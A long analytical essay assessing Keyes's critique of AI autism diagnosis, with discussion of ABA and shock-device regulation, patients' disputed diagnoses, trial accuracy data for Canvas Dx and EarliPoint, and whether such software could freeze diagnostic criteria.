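Keyes links these ideas to several harms. The mildest is the tiring work of acting normal to avoid being shunned, and the worst come from therapy. Keyes says Applied Behaviour Analysis (ABA), a common therapy for autistic children, centres on "aversives", or unpleasant consequences for unwanted behaviour. Keyes quotes Yergeau's list of examples, which includes Tabasco sauce on the tongue and vinegar sprays.

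Behaviour analysts object that ABA now works mainly by rewarding the behaviour a therapist wants. Disability groups that oppose electric shocks gave this some support when they said, in comments backed by Disability Rights California, that only one programme in the United States uses shock devices and that modern treatment theories don't support them. Federal regulators recommended positive behavioural support instead, which grew out of behaviour analysis. So "centres on" looks too strong as a description of ABA today. The objection doesn't cover everything on Keyes's list, though, since a therapist can stop using Tabasco sauce and still withhold attention from a child, and rewards can also train a child to hide harmless behaviour.

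Keyes presents the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts as either the extreme of applied behaviour analysis (ABA) or its logical conclusion. Its staff give residents electric shocks to the skin to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned shock devices for this use in March 2020, two months before *Automating autism* appeared. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, ruling that the agency had no power to ban a device for one use and leave it legal for others. Congress then changed the law to allow such bans, and the FDA proposed a new one in 2024. RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reports the agency's estimate that about 50 people had treatment plans that allowed shocks.

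The FDA expected to issue the final rule in May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026), but it missed that date. No federal ban was in force in early June, when *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices* (2026) reported that 54 of 347 residents were subject to shocks.

Keyes writes that "of course the center has not been shut down", because others don't regard those inside as people. Keyes cites research on lawsuits against the centre in which autistic people testified about what had happened to them and courts gave more weight to the doctors. This is the closest the paper comes to documenting a case that fits its whole argument. The bans on the shocks complicate this example, because officials tried to stop them on ordinary grounds of risk, including burns and post-traumatic stress, and the first attempt failed because of a gap in the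 FDA's legal powers. AI research can't have caused any of this, since the centre was using shocks long before the diagnostic papers existed, and Keyes claims only that it has a small reinforcing effect.

### A disputed diagnosis

The argument applies most directly to AI when someone challenges a result. Most guidelines for AI ethics rely on three principles: fairness (a system shouldn't discriminate), transparency (its makers should disclose the reasons for a decision) and accountability (someone must answer for harm). Keyes argues that all three depend on other people recognising the injured person and listening to them. If the people who build AI regard autistic people as unable to know or communicate, there is "no viable way" for autistic people to use these remedies, which Keyes calls an impasse.

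Keyes asks whose view would prevail in a dispute over an algorithm's diagnosis but doesn't work through an example. Suppose a program analyses a video of a man and labels him autistic, but he disagrees and says he avoided the camera because he was nervous. A fairness audit will count his result as an error only if a clinician has already sided with him. Transparency gives him a list of what the program measured, such as gaze and pauses, but his explanations help only if someone believes them. When he complains, the clinician has to weigh his word against a score that marks him as a poor judge of himself, so the label becomes a reason to ignore his objection to it.

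A woman whom the program labels non-autistic, but who thinks she is autistic, has a different problem. She says she taught herself to make eye contact and has to concentrate to keep it up. Her result gives no reason to doubt her self-knowledge, so at first she is easier to believe than the man. But to show that she is autistic she has to describe her own mind clearly, and a clinician who thinks autistic people can't do this may take her clarity as evidence that she isn't.

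Both still have options if the clinician is open-minded, because a second assessor could talk to their families or observe them for longer. An audit can also compare error rates without relying on patients' testimony. "No viable way" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it fits a service in which the people who handle complaints share the assumptions of the people who built the program. Bennett and Keyes had already argued for moving from fairness to justice, which would also require a system's makers to repair past harm, but someone would still have to believe that the harm took place.

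In *Definition drives design* (2022), Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues accept Keyes's point that automated diagnosis can take away disabled people's agency, but deny that ableism is unavoidable in AI. They trace it to particular decisions about what problem to solve, which data to use and what the result is for. For example, a program that reads medical records could search for a person's impairments or for the support the person needs. They want disabled people to share in these decisions from the start, since asking for feedback later often changes little. Autistic people would then be involved before anything went wrong, provided the designers thought them worth listening to.

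### Speaking for others, and Keyes's remedies

Many diagnostic tools are for toddlers, who can't testify, so someone has to speak for them. The law has long let guardians represent babies and advocates represent adults who can't follow a hearing, without settling what a person is. Keyes doesn't consider supported representation of this kind, but together with communication aids and more time, it might provide much of the accountability that Keyes thinks is missing.

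Representation has its own risks. Reynolds and Timpe draw on the philosopher Eva Kittay, who writes about caring for her disabled daughter. Kittay argues that caring closely for someone can give real knowledge of their experience, but that a carer's good intentions can also get in the way of what the person needs. When the FDA banned the Rotenberg centre's shock devices in 2020, the centre complained that officials would not meet residents' parents, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA Bans Devices Used To Shock Those With Developmental Disabilities*. But a parent who speaks for a resident may support the treatment that the resident is trying to refuse. Representation protects people only if their own signals, including nonverbal refusals, can overrule the representative.

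Keyes looks instead to philosophy, and suggests three sources of ideas:

- **Hermeneutical resistance**, a term from José Medina, means developing ways of knowing and communicating that push back against a single approved idea of who counts as a knower. The double empathy problem is a good example, because it gives autistic people a way to describe a failed conversation without taking all the blame.
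- **Care ethics** treats everyone as dependent on relationships and communities, so that needing help to communicate no longer makes someone less of a person.
- **Posthumanist ethics**, associated with Karen Barad, tries to describe agency and ethics without starting from the individual human subject.

The second idea has the clearest practical use, since a clinic could treat a communication aid or a trusted interpreter as part of how a patient speaks. But Reynolds and Timpe note that care ethics is often criticised because it can put the carer's voice ahead of that of the person cared for. Keyes makes the same complaint about researchers who consult only parents. Posthumanist ethics is much further from practice, and Keyes doesn't explain how it would help anyone appeal against a diagnosis.

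Keyes doubts that any of these would settle the matter. They write that any line we draw around personhood and knowledge will leave someone out, so we should avoid "treating any mechanism, or set of principles, as settled". The warning is reasonable, but a clinic that receives a complaint still needs a rule for deciding whom to believe, even if it expects to revise the rule.

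## Case histories, trials and surveys of diagnostic tools

Keyes thinks diagnostic software could do harm even if it were so accurate that patients rarely had grounds to dispute it. In *Condition Critical*, an essay in Real Life, Keyes argues that developers see diagnosis as a series of separate tasks, any of which a program could take over. But a doctor who assesses a child also learns things she needs to recommend support, and a program that returns only a label can't pass them on. A clinic could avoid that loss by keeping the doctor involved in the assessment, so this objection depends on how clinics use the software.

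Bennett and Keyes raise a problem that would remain even if developers added enough girls and Black children to the training data for a program to work equally well for everyone. Psychiatrists would still decide who counts as autistic, and they could cite the software as well as their medical credentials to support their decisions. Bennett and Keyes expect the patient's own account to carry even less weight as a result. Researchers could test this prediction by recording how often doctors change their minds after they see the software's output.

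*Truth from the machine* extends the worry from the clinic to the public. Keyes, Hitzig and Blell argue that when people see AI as a source of scientific truth, it may make harmful ideas about identity look legitimate. Their cases include a "gay face" detector, software meant to tell from a face whether someone is gay. By their count, the paper behind it received 305 citations in under two years, as well as coverage in the New York Times and The Economist. This shows attention but not necessarily belief, since critics cite papers too.

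In *Autism and the Making of Emotion AI*, Nagy (2022) describes how developers of software that reads emotions from faces used autism to promote their work, to decide how a computer should represent emotion, and to test what they built. Companies then treated emotional data as an asset and mined it from their platforms' users.

### How autism became a separate diagnosis

In *Condition Critical*, Keyes attributes the split between autism and childhood schizophrenia to white parents' racism, citing Eyal and colleagues for this history. Keyes dates the push for the split to the 1980s and says new research did not cause it.

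The dates count against the stronger parts of the story. Leo Kanner described autism as a distinct condition in 1943. In 1971 the British psychiatrist Israel Kolvin compared children whose difficulties began before the age of three with children who became psychotic later, and found that the later group looked much more like adults with schizophrenia. Michael Rutter argued the following year for separating autism from schizophrenia, and the American Psychiatric Association did so in the third edition of its manual, in 1980. A push during the 1980s would have come too late to cause the separation, and research clearly contributed to it.

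In *The Autism Matrix* (2010), Eyal and colleagues mainly argue that autism became a useful label for many children after large institutions for people with intellectual disabilities closed. Children who would have lived there stayed at home, and parents and therapists built new services around them. The large role of parents in this account supports Keyes's argument, as does Jonathan Metzl's *The Protest Psychosis* (2009), which traces how American psychiatrists in the 1960s and 1970s came to associate schizophrenia with Black men. Race plausibly affected which label a child received, and some parents may have wanted to keep their distance from schizophrenia because of that association, but it is a much bigger claim that this caused the split between autism and schizophrenia.

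### What the trials measured

Keyes wrote mostly about research prototypes. The FDA has authorised two products for use with young children, and they work very differently.

Canvas Dx, made by the Californian company Cognoa, combines three sets of answers. A parent fills in a questionnaire on a phone and uploads two home videos, trained analysts watch the videos and answer questions about them, and a doctor answers a third set of questions after observing the child. The software works only from these answers. It passes them through a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before, and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

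EarliPoint, from EarliTec Diagnostics, is closer to the kind of tool Keyes had in mind. A child watches short videos while a camera tracks their eyes, and the software converts their gaze pattern into a score without using anything a parent says.

The main trial of Canvas Dx ran in six American states in 2019 and 2020. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared the software's results with a specialist's diagnosis that at least one other specialist had confirmed without seeing the software's result. All the children had signs of developmental delay, so the test was harder and more realistic than one comparing autistic children with children nobody was worried about.

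Two smaller studies followed. Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, tried Canvas Dx with seven family doctors and paediatricians whom a Missouri programme had already trained to diagnose autism. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tried it in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The fullest recent figures for EarliPoint are in the summary its manufacturer gave the FDA for a March 2026 clearance. The consultancy Innolitics has reproduced that summary.

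In the table, sensitivity and specificity leave out every child for whom the software gave no clear answer.

| Tool and source | Children | Autistic | No clear answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas Dx, Megerian and colleagues | 425, aged 18–72 months | 29% | 68% | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| Canvas Dx, Sohl and colleagues | 80, aged 18–72 months | 60% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
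| Canvas Dx, Resnik and colleagues | 28, aged 18–72 months | 68% | 21% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| EarliPoint, Innolitics | 335, aged 16–30 months | 45% | 8% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| EarliPoint, Innolitics | 477, aged 31–95 months | 51% | 23% | 77.1% | 78.6% |

The 98.4% sensitivity in the first row covers only the 64 autistic children for whom Canvas Dx gave an answer. Specialists diagnosed 122 children as autistic. Canvas Dx flagged 63 of them, missed one, and gave no answer for the other 58. Megerian and colleagues also calculated the results with every missing answer counted as an error, which lowers sensitivity to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. This is too harsh, because a forced guess would sometimes be right. Still, only about one in three families in the trial got any answer from the software.

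Cognoa has since changed the thresholds so that fewer children get an indeterminate result. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, reports that 63% of 254 children assessed in ordinary use got a positive or negative result. Of those results, 92.4% of the positive ones and 97.6% of the negative ones were correct.

The perfect scores in Missouri are much weaker evidence of the software's accuracy than they appear. The doctor who made each final diagnosis had filled in one of the software's three questionnaires and had seen the software's output before deciding. You would expect the diagnoses to match that output if the software was accurate, but also if the doctors deferred to it. Cognoa sponsored the study and employed several of its authors, as well as several of Megerian's.

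EarliPoint's accuracy figures leave out 252 of the 1,064 children in its two trials because the specialists were unsure of their own diagnosis. According to *Digital Mental Health*, including those children lowers sensitivity in the younger group from 78.0% to 71.0% and specificity from 85.4% to 80.7% (all four figures date from before the software had a "borderline" category). The exclusion is understandable, since nobody can score a program against a diagnosis that the experts don't trust. But the trials therefore can't show whether the software was right about these children, the ones for whom a clinic would most like help.

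This is good evidence for Keyes's doubts about ground truth, and it comes from the manufacturer. To show that its own experts were unusually confident, EarliTec had to publish how often they were unsure. Its summary also cites research in which clinicians were fully certain of only 60% of their autism diagnoses.

*Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (2023) reports two eye-tracking studies covering 1,089 children in total. Sensitivity was about 81% in both, and specificity was 89.9% in the first and 82.3% in the second. The 2026 figures for older children are lower than all of these. Autism may be harder to detect from gaze in a six-year-old than in a toddler, though the studies differ in other ways too.

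### What a positive result is worth

Across both age groups, EarliPoint's sensitivity and specificity were each close to 80%, and 81% of its positive results were correct. The 81% figure depends heavily on the proportion of autistic children in the calculation, which was half.

As with the 90% classifier described earlier, a positive result from such a test is much less likely to be correct where autism is rare. A hypothetical test with accuracy closer to EarliPoint's, at exactly 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would flag 24 of the 30 autistic children in a group of 1,000, along with 194 of the others, so only 11% of its positive results would be correct. In a group of 1,000 with 500 autistic children, it would flag 400 of them and 100 of the others, and 80% of its positive results would be correct.

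The FDA cleared EarliPoint only for children about whom a parent, carer or clinician has a concern, so the 11% doesn't describe its approved use. A fairer estimate might use the 29% autism rate from the main Canvas Dx trial, whose children also had signs of delay. At that rate, about 62% of positive results would be right. The 11% is relevant when someone tests every child, as a Duke University team did with a tablet app. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023) enrolled 475 toddlers at routine check-ups. Only children with a worrying questionnaire score, or whose parent or doctor had a concern, went on to a full assessment, so the study would count an autistic toddler whom everyone had overlooked as not autistic.

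These numbers are a reason to listen to people who dispute a result, regardless of any theory of personhood. In the group where 11% of positive results are right, a mother who says her son's positive result is wrong will usually be correct even if she is only guessing. Where 80% are right, she would be correct one time in five by guessing, but she probably isn't guessing. She may know that he was tired, or that he behaves quite differently with his sister, so her objection adds evidence that the software didn't have.

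Negative results call for the same caution. Of the 178 older children who got a negative result in EarliPoint's trial, 46 were autistic, about one in four. A parent who doubted a result of "not consistent with autism" would have had reasonable grounds for seeking a second opinion.

### Whether the tools assist clinicians or replace them

Both products legally belong to a class that the FDA calls a "diagnosis aid", as its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records for EarliPoint. A clinician must prescribe them, and their labels must warn that they are not stand-alone diagnostics. FDA slides (2025) describe the output of such tools as "a statistical estimate". EarliTec is less careful in its own summary, which states that its software "provides a diagnosis for ASD". The difference matters to Bennett and Keyes's argument because a doctor may find an estimate easier to overrule than a diagnosis.

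In practice, too, the doctors in Missouri still had plenty to do. They decided that 32 of the 80 children were not autistic. Canvas Dx had given a negative result for two of those and no answer for the other 30. Three of the seven doctors thought the tool saved them time overall, two disagreed and two weren't sure.

Families there waited an average of 39 days from enrolment to diagnosis, and half waited about two weeks or less. Nearby specialist centres had typical waits of 180 to 264 days for a first appointment. The difference would mean a lot to families, but it is hard to credit it to the software, because the doctors could already diagnose autism themselves and the study had no comparison group in which they did so without Canvas Dx. Training more family doctors might have achieved most of the gain.

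The trials offer only limited evidence on whether doctors defer to the software. In Missouri, no doctor went against any of its 42 definite results. In Washington, the specialists' final diagnosis differed from the software's in two of 22 cases, one in each direction. Specialists may feel freer to disagree with a machine than family doctors do. In a proper test, doctors would write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's output, and researchers would then check who changed their diagnosis and whether the change was correct.

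The trials also covered children only up to the age of seven. Keyes's argument is strongest for people who can speak up about their own diagnosis, and most of the children in these studies were too young to do that. Erden, Hummerstone and Rainey, in *Automating autism assessment* (2021), considered adults, who in England were then waiting nearly a year on average. They thought software might reduce waits and miss fewer people who have learned to hide their autism, if its makers accounted for this masking. But they doubted it would do much about the shortage of specialists, because most tools add to a clinician's work and someone still has to interpret the output. They also noted that a program may score a person's intense concentration as a success without detecting how distressing it is. Clinicians have a good practical reason to ask adults about this, since adults could tell them.

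### What families think, and whether earlier is better

Parents in these studies liked the process. In Missouri, 50 of 54 were satisfied with their child's evaluation and 67 of 73 were comfortable with Canvas Dx. Resnik and colleagues also reported high satisfaction among the 15 caregivers who responded, out of 27 invited. The samples are small, and parents who got an answer months early had good reason to be pleased. The fixed questions in Resnik's survey covered comfort, ease of use, time and trust in the diagnosis, but not what happened when a parent disagreed.

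Neither study surveyed autistic adults. In the ranking exercise in Scotland, autistic people put diagnosis and the support that follows it second among 25 research topics. This suggests that many would welcome a faster route to diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether they would accept one that uses a camera.

Makers of diagnostic tools assume that earlier diagnosis helps. Sohl and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which therapy that began at 18 months worked better than therapy that began at 27 months. This is decent evidence about the timing of one treatment for children who already had a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that finding more children sooner would help them. Researchers also usually measure success by skills such as language and social communication, measures Keyes might accept in part. The evidence for screening was weaker still in 2016, when the US Preventive Services Task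 Force concluded that it couldn't judge the balance of benefits and harms of screening young children about whom nobody had raised a concern.

Early diagnoses also don't always last. In a 2023 study, Harstad and colleagues reassessed 213 children who had been diagnosed with autism between the ages of one and three. At ages five to seven, 37% no longer met the criteria. Some may have changed as they grew up or learned to cope, and some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong.

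Bennett and Keyes's objection to early diagnosis goes beyond harmful therapies. They connect the label with the murder of autistic children in so-called mercy killings, and write that diagnostic software designed without considering this "might well be considered death too". This claim is far too strong, because they give no evidence that an earlier label makes such killings more likely, and a late diagnosis leaves a child without support in the meantime. Autistic people's own reports also count against it. Oredipe and colleagues surveyed 78 autistic university students for a 2023 paper, and those who had learned they were autistic at a younger age reported better wellbeing and quality of life. University students aren't typical, and families who tell a child early may be more supportive in general, but this is the kind of evidence that Keyes asks researchers to collect.

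### Whether software would freeze the criteria

Keyes's most original prediction, made in *Condition Critical*, is that clinics which depend on video-only software would find it hard to add speech or sound to the criteria. The precedent is Harry Benjamin's scale. In *The Body Instrumental*, Keyes illustrates the mechanism by joking that we call it a bug when a program assumes men have short hair, but start treating long-haired men as the bug once everyone relies on the program.

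The comparison with Benjamin is imperfect. Doctors used his scale to decide whom to treat, so it served as the criteria. The autism tools have to match diagnoses that clinicians make using the DSM, and the FDA requires makers to test them against such diagnoses. For now the software has to conform to the criteria, but Keyes predicts that it will start to influence them once replacing it becomes expensive.

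Canvas Dx doesn't fit the forecast well. Its analysts already record speech, and its makers could add a question about something new without replacing any cameras. Its 2025 clearance also allows planned updates to the model and its thresholds.

EarliPoint fits the critique better. It measures only where a child looks, and the FDA's record shows no such plan for updates. To extend the age range, EarliTec ran a second trial and then waited five months for a decision. Changing what the device measures would presumably take at least as much work, which would give the company a financial interest in gaze remaining important to diagnosis.

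A program trained on old records can keep applying the standards of the clinicians who made them after those standards have changed. Erden and colleagues note that the DSM-5 merged several earlier diagnoses into one, and that some people diagnosed in the 1980s would not qualify today. Researchers could check now for reliance on outdated standards by comparing a program's errors on children diagnosed under different editions of the DSM.

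Nobody has yet tested the larger prediction. The last full edition of the DSM came out in 2013, eight years before the FDA authorised Canvas Dx, so psychiatrists have not yet had to rewrite the criteria with these systems already in clinics. The next full revision will be the first real chance to see whether anyone opposes a change because the software couldn't handle it.
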